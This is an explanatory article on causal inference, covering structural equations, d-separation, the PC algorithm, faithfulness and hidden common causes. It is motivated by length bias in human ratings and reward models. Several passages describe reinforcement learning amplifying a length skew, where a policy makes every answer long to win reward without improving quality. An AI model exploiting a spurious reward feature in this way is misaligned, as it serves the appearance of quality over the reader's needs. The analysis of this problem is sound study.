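# Recovering causal structure from observational data, and telling causes of reward from spurious correlates

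## Causal graphs, interventions and confounding

People tend to give longer written answers higher ratings, but length may not be the cause. Someone who knows the subject may write both more and better, in which case padding a weak answer would not raise its rating. Causal inference is the branch of statistics that studies what would happen to one quantity if somebody changed another, and when observational data, meaning records made without an experiment, can answer that question. This matters to developers of language models because they use human ratings to train models, and a model can learn to write at length whether or not that helps readers.

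*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how length can be confounded with quality in human preferences. A language model wrote answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, and practising lawyers chose which of two answers they preferred. They chose the better answer 66.9% of the time, but it was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs, so their choices alone could not show whether they were responding to quality or length. The researchers then kept each top-quality answer unchanged and had the model rewrite the weaker one, aiming to make it longer than the top-quality answer by as many words as it had been shorter. Twelve of the lawyers repeated 300 of their earlier comparisons with the rewritten answers. The share in which they preferred the top-quality answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

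If being longer helps an answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and nothing else about the answers changed, then 13.3 points of the original 20.3-point lead over an even split are associated with length and 7.0 are not. The estimate is imprecise (the part not associated with length could be anywhere from 6% to 57% of the lead), and Yang and colleagues do not claim that the 13.3 points measure a bias. A longer legal answer may contain more useful analysis, and rewriting an answer to a word target may change more than its length. Defining a change in length alone requires some notation.

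### Structural equations and the causal graph

A structural equation describes how a variable's direct causes determine its value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill. The gas level equals the knob setting if the gas is connected and zero otherwise, and the flame equals the gas level if someone presses the igniter and zero otherwise. These equations run only from cause to effect. Solving the second for the gas level would not show how changing the flame affects the gas, since lighting kerosene in the grill produces a flame without sending any gas through the pipe.

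For the rated answers, let $C$ be the care a writer takes, $L$ the length of the answer and $R$ its rating:

$$C = U_C, \qquad L = f_L(C, U_L), \qquad R = f_R(C, L, U_R).$$

The $U$ terms stand for everything the model leaves unexplained, such as a writer's deadline or a rater's mood. The causal graph shows the same system, with an arrow from each variable on the right of an equation to the variable on the left. Here the arrows are $C \to L$, $C \to R$ and $L \to R$. Following the arrows never leads from a variable back to itself.

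Most of the assumptions in such a graph lie in its missing arrows. *Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) explains that an arrow only allows for an influence, which may be zero, while a missing arrow asserts that there is none. Leaving out $R \to L$ is safe because the writer finishes before the rater starts. Assuming that the $U$ terms are independent of one another is riskier, because it rules out any further common cause of length and rating, such as a topic that invites long answers and also pleases raters.

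Together with the probabilities of the $U$ terms, the equations generate the observed distribution $P(C, L, R)$: how often each combination of care, length and rating turns up when nobody interferes. If the $U$ terms are independent, this distribution splits into one factor for each variable given its direct causes,

$$P(c, l, r) = P(c)\,P(l \mid c)\,P(r \mid c, l).$$

### Observing a long answer and making an answer long

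An intervention sets a variable from outside the system. Pearl writes it $do(x)$, which formally means replacing the equation for $X$ with $X = x$ and leaving every other equation unchanged. In the graph, this removes all the arrows into $X$. A randomised trial does this in practice. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a coin flip decides who takes a drug, so education and health insurance no longer influence who takes it.

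For the answers, $do(\text{long})$ removes the factor $P(l \mid c)$, since care no longer has any say in length. Compare the two probabilities that result:

$$P(r \mid \text{long}) = \sum_c P(c \mid \text{long})\,P(r \mid c, \text{long})$$

$$P(r \mid do(\text{long})) = \sum_c P(c)\,P(r \mid c, \text{long})$$

The two lines differ only in their weights. Careful writers are over-represented among answers that happen to be long, so the first line gives them extra weight. The second line doesn't, because making every answer long leaves the mix of writers unchanged.

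Suppose half of all answers come from careful writers, who write long answers 80% of the time, and the other half come from careless writers, who do so 20% of the time. In one case, raters ignore length and give a high mark to 80% of answers from careful writers and 30% of those from careless writers. In another, raters ignore care and give a high mark to 70% of long answers and 40% of short ones.

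| Share of answers with a high mark | Raters respond to care only | Raters respond to length only |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that happen to be long | 70% | 70% |
| Answers that happen to be short | 40% | 40% |
| All answers, after someone makes them long | 55% | 70% |
| All answers, after someone makes them short | 55% | 40% |

An analyst who has only records of length and rating cannot tell the two worlds apart, however many records there are. Records of the writers' care would help, because in the care-only world long and short answers by equally careful writers do equally well. But this comparison requires the analyst to assume that care comes before length and that nothing else affects both length and rating. Pearl makes the general point that every causal conclusion depends on some causal assumption that observational data cannot test.

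In the linear case, he gives the exact size of the error. Let $y = \beta x + u_Y$, with $X$ and $Y$ scaled to mean zero and variance one. Setting $X$ to $x$ changes the expected value of $Y$ to $\beta x$, regardless of the background factors. The covariance of $X$ and $Y$ in the data, however, is $\beta + \mathrm{Cov}(U_X, U_Y)$. The second term comes from shared background causes and can be large even when $\beta$ is zero.

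By this standard, the lawyers' second round only approximated $do(\text{long})$. The language model rewrote the weaker answers, so their content may have changed along with their length. Padding a text and adding analysis both lengthen it but may affect a reader differently, so an intervention on "length" is well defined only when the method of lengthening is specified.

### Three sources of correlation

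Apart from chance, two variables can correlate for three reasons. One may cause the other, possibly through intermediate steps. A third variable may cause both. Or there may be selection, where both variables affect whether a case gets into the data.

School essays provide an example of a common cause. *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) analysed 2,389 English essays by German and Swiss pupils, scored by trained examiners. More proficient pupils wrote longer essays (a correlation of 0.36) and got better scores. Essays one standard deviation longer scored 0.59 standard deviations higher on average, but only 0.41 higher when proficiency was held fixed, so proficiency explained part of the link. The rest might be an effect of length itself, but it could also reflect aspects of proficiency that, as the researchers acknowledge, were not captured by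 their measures, which were grades, reading and listening tests, and pupils' ratings of their own writing.

A common cause of this kind is a confounder. Pearl shows that correlating with both the supposed cause and the outcome is not enough to make a variable a confounder, because a variable on the path from cause to outcome also correlates with both. For example, if writers with more room cover more points, and raters reward those points, then length raises ratings partly through coverage, and an analyst who holds coverage fixed removes part of the effect under study. If writers instead decide what to cover first, and covering more makes the answer longer, coverage is a confounder and the analyst should hold it fixed. The correlations can look the same in both cases, and which case describes human raters is unsettled. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025),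 a paper on removing the effect of length from trained models, leaves open whether people's preferences are independent of length, since people often favour detailed answers, which take more space.

Selection is easier to overlook. In a second study, Fleckenstein and colleagues picked 45 of the essays, five for each combination of three lengths and three scores given by examiners, so that score and length were unrelated within the set. The 84 trainee teachers who then rated them gave the short essays 3.11 on average and the long ones 2.70, with most of the gap among the weakest essays. This gap could come from how the essays were selected rather than from a dislike of length. If the examiners had rewarded length, a short essay would have needed better substance than a long one to reach the same score. Trainees who paid no attention to length would then have preferred the short essays anyway.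 The researchers raise this possibility, though they find it implausible that beginners judge with less bias than trained examiners.

Here the examiners' score is a collider, a variable into which two arrows point. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, a guide for medical researchers, explains that a confounder can bias an estimate when the analyst fails to condition on it (hold it fixed or look only at cases with a given value), whereas a collider can bias an estimate when the analyst does condition on it. Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017) argue in *Collider scope* that people's decisions to join or leave a large health study can amount to conditioning on a collider before the analysis begins. If so, an unrepresentative sample can distort associations as well as averages, although researchers often assume that associations are largely unaffected.

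### Reading independence off a graph

Two variables in a large graph may be connected by several paths, some of which run against the direction of the arrows. A rule called d-separation uses three small patterns to determine which paths can carry a correlation.

In a chain such as gas knob → gas level → flame, the first variable affects the last through the middle one. The knob and the flame are correlated. Once the gas level is known, the knob's position gives no further information about the flame, so conditioning on the middle variable blocks the path.

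In a fork, the middle variable is a common cause of the other two, as in length ← care → rating in the world where raters ignore length. Length and rating correlate across all answers, but among careful writers, 80% of both long and short answers get a high mark. Conditioning on the middle variable blocks this path as well.

The rule reverses for a collider. The path is blocked until we condition on the common effect or on a consequence of it. Pearl's example is two fair coins tossed separately, so that neither outcome carries information about the other. If a truthful witness reports that at least one coin shows tails, the chance that the first coin shows tails rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If the second coin then turns out to show heads, the first must show tails. Given the report, the coins are dependent, though neither affects the other. The common effect here is whether at least one coin shows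 tails, and the witness's report is a consequence of it.

A set of variables $S$ blocks a path if the path contains a variable in $S$ that is not a collider on that path, or a collider that is not in $S$ and has no direct or indirect effects in $S$. If $S$ blocks every path between $X$ and $Y$, then $S$ d-separates them, and $X$ and $Y$ are independent given $S$ in every distribution the graph can generate.

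A longer path shows how the rule works in use. Suppose that a website publishes answers that are either careful or on a popular topic, and that popular topics attract generous raters:

length ← care → published ← popularity → rating

Across all submitted answers, the path is blocked at "published", where two arrows meet. Data collected from the website include only published answers, and this selection opens the path. Among published answers, a short one is more likely to be a careless answer that was published because its topic was popular, and a generous rater is more likely to have marked it. Recording the writers' care and conditioning on it would block the path again.

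D-separation yields predictions about independence, so data can contradict a graph. But data often cannot identify a single graph, because different graphs, such as the chain and the fork above, can imply the same independences. Such graphs are called Markov equivalent.

### How training uses correlations

Reward models and policies learn from data of this kind. To train a reward model, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which one a person preferred. The model gives each answer a score $r$, and developers usually assume that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability $e^{r_A}/(e^{r_A}+e^{r_B})$. Training adjusts the model to fit these probabilities to the recorded choices as closely as possible. A policy is the system that acts, in this case the language model that writes the answers. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that its answers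 get higher scores from the reward model. Developers can also train a policy by imitation, where it learns to reproduce what people did in recorded situations.

Fitting a reward model and imitating people are both cases of empirical risk minimisation, the search for the function $f$ with the smallest average error on the data:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ is the recorded outcome and $\ell$ measures the error. No term in this sum depends on why $x$ predicts $y$. If long answers win more often, giving credit for length lowers the error equally whether raters like length, careful writers write longer answers, or a website's selection produced the pattern.

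The mistake does harm when a policy acts on the prediction. In the care-only world of the table, a reward model whose only input is length correctly predicts that 70% of long answers get high marks. A policy trained on that model makes every answer long. This is the intervention $do(\text{long})$, and it leaves the share of high marks at 55%.

In real preference data, preferred answers also tend to be longer, though perhaps not by much. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that they were only slightly longer than rejected ones on average, and that length was weakly linked to preference. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), reviewing earlier experiments, reports that reinforcement learning from human feedback greatly amplifies a slight skew towards length in the data. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) attributes reward models' preference for long answers to spurious correlations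 in their training data, that is, to features that predict the reward without producing it. The lawyers' results are a reason to be cautious about that explanation, since longer answers may also contain more of the substance readers want.

### Three separate questions

Discussions of length and reward can easily confuse three questions that need different evidence. The first is which causal graph is true, that is, whether length affects the rating or care accounts for the whole correlation. The second is how large the effect is. The graph alone can't settle this, since an arrow from length to rating is compatible with an effect of thirty points or a tenth of a point. The third is which features a trained reward model uses. These may differ from the features that mattered to the people who supplied the ratings. For example, the model may rely on length even where those people are indifferent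 to it.

The question about the model is more practical to study because anyone with access to the model can experiment on it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) did so with grade-school mathematics, where terse and wordy answers can be equally correct. With correctness held fixed, a reward model built on DeBERTa, an older language model, scored wordy answers higher, while some state-of-the-art reward models scored them lower. Neither finding is evidence of how human raters would have judged the same answers.

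## What conditional independence reveals when nothing is hidden

An analyst can often recover part of a causal graph from observational data alone. Each candidate graph implies a set of conditional independences, which can be read off using d-separation, and the analyst keeps the graphs whose implied independences match the data. How much of the graph the analyst can recover depends on assumptions about how graphs and data are related, and on how many graphs imply the same independences.

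Judea Pearl's standard example has five variables. The season affects whether it rains and whether a garden sprinkler is on. Rain and the sprinkler can each make the pavement wet, and wet pavement is slippery. The true graph has five arrows: season → rain, season → sprinkler, rain → wet, sprinkler → wet and wet → slippery.

### Four assumptions

Most methods that recover graphs from independences start from the same four assumptions, which *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) lists in an appendix. One is acyclicity, meaning the arrows never lead from a variable back to itself. Another is that there are no hidden common causes, meaning anything that affects two recorded variables is also recorded. An analyst with no record of the season, for example, would find that rain and sprinkler use correlate and might wrongly draw an arrow between them.

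Under the causal Markov condition, each variable is independent, given its direct causes, of every other variable it does not affect. For example, once we know whether the pavement is wet, knowing the season doesn't further help us predict whether it is slippery. *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (2026) points out that this condition holds by construction if we assume that a structural causal model generated the data, though that is a substantial assumption.

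Faithfulness is the converse: every independence in the data must follow from the graph. Let $I(G)$ be the set of independences that a graph $G$ implies and $I(P)$ the set that holds in the distribution $P$. Then the two conditions are

$$\text{Markov: } I(G) \subseteq I(P), \qquad\qquad \text{faithfulness: } I(G) = I(P).$$

The Markov condition alone excludes very little. Zhang and Spirtes, in *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference*, note that a graph with an arrow between every two variables is compatible with any pattern of independence, since it implies none. Graphs with fewer arrows can also satisfy the condition and be badly wrong. One can take the variables in any order and draw arrows into each from the smallest set of earlier variables that makes it independent of the other earlier ones. In the order wet, slippery, sprinkler, rain, season, this produces six arrows,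 including wet → rain, wet → sprinkler and sprinkler → rain. *Bayesian Networks Aren’t Necessarily Causal*, a forum post, arrives at the same absurd arrows. Every independence that this graph implies holds in the data, but rain and sprinkler are also independent given the season, and a graph with an arrow between them cannot imply that. Of the four assumptions, only faithfulness excludes the six-arrow graph.

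### Which graphs are equivalent

Even with all four assumptions, Markov equivalent graphs remain indistinguishable. Verma and Pearl (1990) proved in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* that two graphs are Markov equivalent exactly when they have the same adjacencies and the same unshielded colliders. Two variables are adjacent if an arrow joins them in either direction, and a collider $a \to c \leftarrow b$ is unshielded if $a$ and $b$ are not adjacent.

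With three variables, the chain $a \to b \to c$, the reversed chain and the fork $a \leftarrow b \to c$ all imply that $a$ and $c$ are independent given $b$. Bayes' rule converts the factors of one into those of another,

$$P(a)\,P(b \mid a)\,P(c \mid b) = P(b)\,P(a \mid b)\,P(c \mid b) = P(c)\,P(b \mid c)\,P(a \mid b),$$

so any distribution that one of them can generate, the others can generate too. The collider $a \to b \leftarrow c$ has the factors $P(a)\,P(c)\,P(b \mid a, c)$. It makes $a$ and $c$ independent when nobody conditions on $b$, which the other three graphs do not imply.

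In larger graphs, adjacency still affects which conditional independences hold in the data. If an arrow joins two variables $a$ and $b$, no conditioning set d-separates them, because a path made of a single arrow has no middle variable to block. If no arrow joins them, some set does separate them. The graph has no cycles, so at least one of them, say $b$, does not affect the other. By the Markov condition, $b$ is then independent of $a$ given $b$'s direct causes.

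Conditional independence also reveals some colliders. Suppose that $a$ and $b$ are both adjacent to $c$ but not to each other. If $c$ is a collider, conditioning on it opens the path between $a$ and $b$, so every set that separates them must exclude $c$. If $c$ is not a collider, the path stays open until we condition on $c$, so every separating set must include it. An arrow between $a$ and $b$ would make this check impossible because no set would separate them, which is why the theorem counts only unshielded colliders.

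Equivalent graphs must therefore agree on both features. To show that agreement is also enough, Verma and Pearl prove by induction that every open path in one graph then has a matching open path in the other.

### The PC algorithm on the sprinkler graph

Verma and Pearl proposed an algorithm that uses this reasoning to recover the graph, but its simplest form might have to try every possible conditioning set for every pair of variables. The PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, tries small sets first and draws them only from variables that are still adjacent to one of the pair. Ramsey, Spirtes and Zhang (2012) list its steps in *Adjacency-Faithfulness and Conservative Causal Inference*. Suppose there are enough sprinkler records for every independence test to give the right answer.

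PC starts with a line between every pair of variables, ten in all, and tests each pair for independence. It finds no independent pairs. Even rain and sprinkler use are correlated, because both depend on the season. PC then repeats the tests conditioning on one neighbouring variable, then on two. Whenever two variables test as independent, PC deletes the line between them and records the conditioning set.

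| Line deleted | Conditioning set recorded |
|---|---|
| rain – sprinkler | season |
| season – slippery | wet |
| rain – slippery | wet |
| sprinkler – slippery | wet |
| season – wet | rain and sprinkler |

The five lines that remain are the true adjacencies. PC next checks the six triples in which two non-adjacent variables share a neighbour, and makes the neighbour a collider if it is not in the pair's recorded set. For rain – wet – sprinkler, the recorded set contains only the season, so PC draws rain → wet ← sprinkler. In the other five triples, the recorded set includes the shared neighbour, so PC adds no arrows.

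The last step draws any arrows that follow from those already found. An arrow from slippery to wet would meet the arrow from rain at wet and form a new unshielded collider, which the tests have ruled out. The arrow must therefore run from wet to slippery.

The lines season – rain and season – sprinkler stay undirected because the tests exclude only rain → season ← sprinkler. That leaves three graphs: the true one, one with rain → season → sprinkler, and one with sprinkler → season → rain. None of them contains a cycle or a new unshielded collider, so by the theorem they are equivalent, and no further independence test on these five variables can separate them. We know that rain doesn't cause the season, but not from these data. If the analyst adds season → rain by hand, the tests still allow sprinkler → season, and the analyst has to rule that out separately.

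### How much stays undecided

Three variables allow 25 different graphs, which fall into 11 equivalence classes.

| Adjacent pairs | Graphs | Equivalence classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| One | 6 | 3 |
| Two | 12 | 6 |
| Three | 6 | 1 |

Four of the 11 classes contain only one graph each. These graphs are the one with no arrows and the three colliders. With four variables there are 543 graphs and 185 classes. *Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models* (Gillispie and Perlman, 2013) counted the classes by computer for up to ten variables. With ten variables, the average class has 3.7 members, and 27.5% of classes have only one. The ratio of classes to graphs seemed to be levelling off at about 0.267.

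Schmid and Sly (2022), in *On the number and size of Markov equivalence classes*, later proved that this ratio does approach a positive constant, though they cite a slightly lower estimate of about 0.254. They also cite simulations in which roughly one graph in 14 is alone in its class. For a large graph picked at random, independence tests would therefore recover every arrow only about 7% of the time, though they would usually leave few alternatives. Real causal systems are not picked at random, and some are much harder to recover. If all ten variables are adjacent to one another, the class contains 3,628,800 graphs and PC recovers no arrows.

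Even a small class can leave the effect of interest undecided. Ni (2026), in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, uses the chain $X \to Y \to W$ with

$$X = \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y = bX + \varepsilon_Y, \qquad W = cY + \varepsilon_W,$$

where the three noise terms are independent and normally distributed. Raising $X$ by one unit raises $W$ by $bc$ on average. The fork and the reversed chain can produce exactly the same data, and in both of them changing $X$ does nothing to $W$. If all three variables have variance one and $b = c = 0.8$, the correlation between $X$ and $W$ is 0.64 in every case, but the effect is 0.64 in the chain and zero in the other two graphs.

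If length has no direct effect on ratings, independence tests on these three variables cannot settle the earlier question of whether length leads to coverage or coverage to length, because the two possibilities are the same chain and fork.

Other effects are the same throughout a class. Zhang and Spirtes discuss a medical graph with the same shape as the sprinkler graph, and their result applies here too. In all three equivalent graphs, the pavement is as likely to be slippery after someone wets it as when it happens to be wet. But the sprinkler's effect on wetness varies, because in one of the three graphs the sprinkler also acts through the season and the rain.

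### Causes that leave no correlation

Zhang and Spirtes report that practitioners generally accept the Markov condition but regard faithfulness as more liable to fail. It can fail when a cause acts along two routes that cancel out. Let $X$ affect $Y$ with strength $a$, let $Y$ affect $Z$ with strength $b$, and let $X$ also affect $Z$ directly with strength $-ab$:

$$X = U_X, \qquad Y = aX + U_Y, \qquad Z = bY - abX + U_Z.$$

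Substituting the equation for $Y$ into the one for $Z$ gives

$$Z = b(aX + U_Y) - abX + U_Z = bU_Y + U_Z.$$

$X$ has dropped out, so $X$ and $Z$ are independent even though $X$ is a direct cause of $Z$. They become dependent once we condition on $Y$, because $Z$ then varies with $-abX$. These are exactly the independences of the collider $X \to Y \leftarrow Z$, so PC returns that graph. The graph correctly implies that changing $X$ has no overall effect on $Z$. But it reverses the arrow between $Y$ and $Z$, and so wrongly implies that changing $Y$ has no effect on $Z$, when a one-unit increase in $Y$ changes $Z$ by $b$.

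In an example Zhang and Spirtes use, birth-control pills promote thrombosis through a chemical in the blood and reduce it by preventing pregnancy. If the two effects balanced exactly, the PC algorithm, given records of pills, pregnancy and thrombosis, would output a graph in which thrombosis causes pregnancy. More data would not expose the error, because the wrong graph matches the distribution perfectly.

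Some systems produce such a balance by design. A gardener might run the sprinkler just enough to keep the ground equally wet all year. Wetness would then be independent of the season, even though the season affects it through both the rain and the sprinkler. A thermostat does the same for temperature. The furnace burns more fuel in cold weather, so fuel use closely tracks outdoor temperature, while indoor temperature hardly changes and correlates with neither fuel use nor outdoor temperature. An analyst might wrongly infer that the furnace does not heat the house.

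Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, argues that control systems, which occur throughout the life and social sciences, generally violate faithfulness. A control system holds a variable steady against disturbances. This produces correlations indistinguishable from zero between strongly connected variables, and high correlations between variables with no direct connection. These patterns persist when the system's parameters change. Kennaway concludes that no method requiring faithfulness applies to such systems.

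Deterministic relations can break faithfulness without any balancing. Suppose a gauge measures rainfall in millimetres, a program converts the figure to inches, and a gardener decides how much to water from the figure in inches. Once either figure is known, the other carries no more information about watering. PC therefore deletes the lines between watering and both figures, leaving watering unconnected even though it correlates with both. Verma and Pearl put deterministic variables aside because such variables require a refined version of d-separation.

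An effect may also fail to pass along a chain. In an example that Zhang and Spirtes take from the philosophical literature, a dog bites a terrorist's right hand, so he presses the detonator with his left. The bite affects which hand he uses, and pressing the detonator affects whether the bomb explodes, but the bite makes no difference to the explosion.

In an example adapted from Pearl, two fair coins control a bell. The bell rings with probability 0.2 if the coins match and 0.8 if they differ. Given the result of either coin alone, the bell rings half the time. Every pair of variables is independent, so PC deletes all the lines in its first round of tests, even though the two coins together affect the bell.

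### Is exact cancellation too unlikely to matter?

Defenders of faithfulness reply that an exact cancellation would be an extraordinary coincidence. If the direct effect of $X$ on $Z$ is $d$, cancellation requires $d = -ab$. The values of $a$, $b$ and $d$ that satisfy this equation form a surface in three-dimensional space. A surface has no volume there (it has "measure zero"), so if the strengths come from any smooth probability distribution over that space, the probability of exact cancellation is zero. Verma and Pearl already cited a result of this kind, by Spirtes, Glymour and Richard Scheines, as a reason to assume faithfulness.

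The argument is convincing where nothing ties the strengths to one another. A thermostat does tie them by adjusting the heating to offset the weather, so a smooth distribution over the parameters misdescribes the system. Similarly, the bell would correlate with the first coin if the second were biased, but people make coins fair on purpose, just as they often assign exactly half of the participants in a trial to each treatment. Deterministic links also have measure zero among all possible links, yet some, such as unit conversions, are common. Near-cancellations have a positive probability and are hard to tell from exact ones when data are limited.

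Lin and Zhang (2018), in *How to Tackle an Extremely Hard Learning Problem*, also object that infinitely many assumptions fail only on a set of measure zero, so this property can't justify choosing faithfulness over the others. *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* makes a similar objection and names a rival assumption, covariance-faithfulness, which concerns vanishing correlations rather than independences. Either assumption is enough to identify the equivalence class, but an analyst who relies on one when only the other holds will get the wrong graph.

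### Detecting failures and assuming less

Some failures of faithfulness can be detected from the data. One occurs when the gardener keeps the ground equally wet all year. PC finds season and wet independent in its first round and records an empty conditioning set. Because that set contains neither rain nor sprinkler, PC makes each of them a collider between season and wet, which requires an arrow from wet to rain. This conflicts with the triple rain – wet – sprinkler, which still requires an arrow from rain to wet.

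If PC had continued testing, it would have found that conditioning on rain and sprinkler also makes season and wet independent. Under faithfulness, either all sets that separate season from wet include rain or none do. Ramsey and colleagues built this check into a version called conservative PC, which marks a triple as undecided when some separating sets include the middle variable and others don't. In the gardener's case, it marks the triples season – rain – wet and season – sprinkler – wet. It still finds the arrows from rain and sprinkler into wet, and these settle the marked triples, so it ends with the same graph that PC recovers when faithfulness holds.

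Conservative PC needs only the part of faithfulness that concerns adjacency, which says that two adjacent variables remain dependent whatever the analyst conditions on. Zhang and Spirtes assume even less, only the Markov condition and that no arrow in the true graph is superfluous. They prove that a failure of faithfulness can go undetected only if the graph contains three mutually adjacent variables whose effects cancel, as in the example with $-ab$. The failures in the dog bite and coin examples are detectable, as is the one in Zhang and Spirtes's version of the thermostat, which has separate records of furnace and temperature at successive times.

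This answers Kennaway only in part. An analyst who detects a failure knows to distrust the method, but still doesn't know which arrows are missing. Zhang and Spirtes also acknowledge that the control of an economy is an exception to their view that undetectable cancellations are unlikely.

Lin and Zhang consider what a method should do if it assumes the Markov condition but not faithfulness. The triangle with the cancelling effects and the collider $X \to Y \leftarrow Z$ can generate identical data, so any method must be wrong about one of them. They ask that, with unlimited data, a method should find the right equivalence class for almost every distribution that each graph can generate, and that where it succeeds, it should still succeed if the probabilities change slightly.

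Suppose a method chose the triangle for the cancelling distribution. By the second requirement, it would have to choose the triangle for all distributions close to that one, since a triangle can generate any distribution over three variables. Some of those nearby distributions also come from colliders, and the method would be wrong about every one of them, which violates the first requirement. It must therefore choose the collider. More generally, Lin and Zhang prove that a method meeting both requirements can succeed only where the true graph $G$ satisfies a condition known as Pearl's minimality, which says that there is no graph $G'$ with

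$$I(G) \subset I(G') \subseteq I(P).$$

The condition on $G$ is that no other graph accounts for all the independences $G$ does, plus further ones in the data. The six-arrow sprinkler graph fails this test because the true graph accounts for all the independences it does and more. The proof that some method meets the requirements covers only variables with finitely many values.

The result justifies a policy for choosing graphs, but it is not evidence that cancellations are absent. If the true graph is a cancelling triangle, a method that follows the policy will return the wrong graph.

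Minimality alone often leaves too many candidate graphs. With the coins and the bell, any of the three variables could be the collider, as *Operationalising Weaker Faithfulness* (2026) shows for noisy relations of this type. Teh, Sadeghi and Soo (2024) explain the difficulty in general terms in *A General Framework on Conditions for Constraint-based Causal Learning*. If an algorithm outputs all graphs that have a certain property in relation to the data, and equivalent graphs always share that property, then the algorithm is correct exactly when the true graph has the property and every other graph that has it is equivalent to the true one. A looser property is easier for the true graph to satisfy, but also easier for graphs that are not equivalent to it.

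Teh and colleagues find that, among algorithms that output graphs satisfying one of the known minimality conditions, the least demanding requirement is that the true graph has as few arrows as any graph that satisfies the Markov condition for the data, and that any other such graph with equally few arrows is equivalent to it. This is weaker than faithfulness. The gardener's system meets the requirement if its relations are linear, because all five adjacencies are necessary and no inequivalent way of directing them fits the data. The cancelling triangle fails because it has three arrows and the collider has only two. The coins and the bell also fail, because three inequivalent colliders have two arrows each. Teh and colleagues argue that going beyond faithfulness on the basis of Pearl's minimality requires something extra, such as background knowledge. In the bell example, knowing that the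 bell rang after the coins had landed is enough.

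## Genuine causes and spurious associations when variables are hidden

The PC algorithm assumes that the analyst has recorded every common cause of the variables under study, but analysts can rarely be sure they have. Some critics hold that observational data can never distinguish a cause from a hidden common cause, and they are right when there are only two variables. *The lesson of causal discovery algorithms for quantum correlations* (2012) explains that a hidden variable with one state for each combination of recorded values can account for any correlation, because each state can determine which combination occurs.

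Disciplines disagree about how far more variables help. In *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, Papineau (2025) says that epidemiologists and social scientists tend to think a good choice of variables can often overcome the problem, while enthusiasts for evidence-based medicine trust only randomised trials. In work from 1988 to 1992, presented in *A Theory of Inferred Causation* (Pearl, 2013), Pearl and Thomas Verma argue that with three or more variables, independences in the data can rule out a hidden common cause, provided that we prefer simpler explanations in a sense they define.

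### Minimal latent structures

A latent structure is a causal graph together with a list of its recorded variables. The other variables are hidden, and there can be any number of them. Let $D(L)$ be the set of distributions over the recorded variables that a latent structure $L$ can generate, whatever the form and strength of its arrows. $L$ is consistent with the observed distribution $P$ if $P$ belongs to $D(L)$.

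Consistency excludes too little, since one hidden variable that affects every recorded variable can generate any distribution. Pearl and Verma therefore apply a version of Occam's razor. They prefer $L'$ to $L$ if $L$ can generate everything that $L'$ can and more besides. A consistent structure $L$ is minimal if they prefer no other consistent structure to it, that is, if there is no $L'$ with

$$P \in D(L') \subset D(L).$$

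This preference ignores how many arrows or hidden variables a structure has. It depends only on what other data the structure could have fitted.

A variable $C$ has a causal influence on $E$ if every minimal structure consistent with $P$ contains a directed path from $C$ to $E$, meaning a path that follows the arrows at every step. If only some of the minimal structures contain such a path, the data don't determine whether $C$ influences $E$.

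### Why sneezing makes people wipe their noses

Pearl and Verma's example has four recorded variables: whether a person has a cold, has hay fever, sneezes, and wipes their nose. In the data, colds are independent of hay fever, and wiping is independent of colds and hay fever once we know whether the person sneezes. Any other independences follow logically from these two. The obvious explanation is that colds and hay fever cause sneezing, which causes wiping.

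The data count against the explanation that unrecorded dust causes both sneezing and nose-wiping, and that sneezing has no effect on wiping. Leaving hay fever aside, suppose that 20% of people have a cold, that 20% are near dust independently of this, that either condition always makes a person sneeze, and that people wipe their noses when near dust and at no other time. Then 20% of sneezers with a cold wipe their noses, but all sneezers without a cold do, because they must be near dust. This difference arises because sneezing is a collider between colds and dust, so conditioning on it makes the two dependent. The real data contain no such difference among sneezers. The dust explanation also wrongly implies that people with colds wipe their noses no more often than anyone else.

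The sceptic can repair the explanation by adding arrows from colds and hay fever to wiping. The repaired structure fits the data perfectly if wiping depends on colds, hay fever and dust exactly as it would if sneezing triggered it. Such a match is possible however wiping depends on sneezing, so the repaired structure can generate any data that the obvious one can. But it can also generate data in which colds still predict wiping among sneezers, so it is not minimal. An arrow from wiping to sneezing fails as dust did, because it would also make sneezing a collider.

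Hay fever has an important role in the argument. Without it, the data would also fit a structure in which dust causes wiping and sneezing, and sneezing causes colds:

cold ← sneezing ← dust → wiping

Sneezing is not a collider in this structure, so conditioning on it makes colds and wiping independent, as observed. But if sneezing caused colds, people with hay fever would have more colds, and they don't, so this structure is ruled out.

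However, the data do not establish that colds cause sneezing, because some minimal structures replace the arrow from colds to sneezing with a hidden common cause, such as winter weather.

### The three definitions

Pearl and Verma's definitions, which the blog post *Pearls of Causality #9* restates, turn this reasoning into general tests. A context is a possibly empty set of recorded variables held at particular values.

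**Potential cause.** $X$ is a potential cause of $Y$ if they are dependent in every context, and there are a variable $Z$ and a context $S$ such that

- $Z$ and $X$ are independent given $S$;
- $Z$ and $Y$ are dependent given $S$.

**Genuine cause.** $X$ is a genuine cause of $Y$ if they are dependent in every context, and there are a variable $Z$ and a context $S$ such that

- $Z$ is a potential cause of $X$;
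- $Z$ and $Y$ are dependent given $S$;
- $Z$ and $Y$ are independent given $S$ and $X$.

$X$ is also a genuine cause of $Y$ if a chain of such relations leads from $X$ to $Y$.

**Spurious association.** $X$ and $Y$ are spuriously associated if they are dependent in some context, and there are variables $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ and contexts $S_1$ and $S_2$ such that

- given $S_1$, $Z_1$ is dependent on $X$ and independent of $Y$;
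- given $S_2$, $Z_2$ is dependent on $Y$ and independent of $X$.

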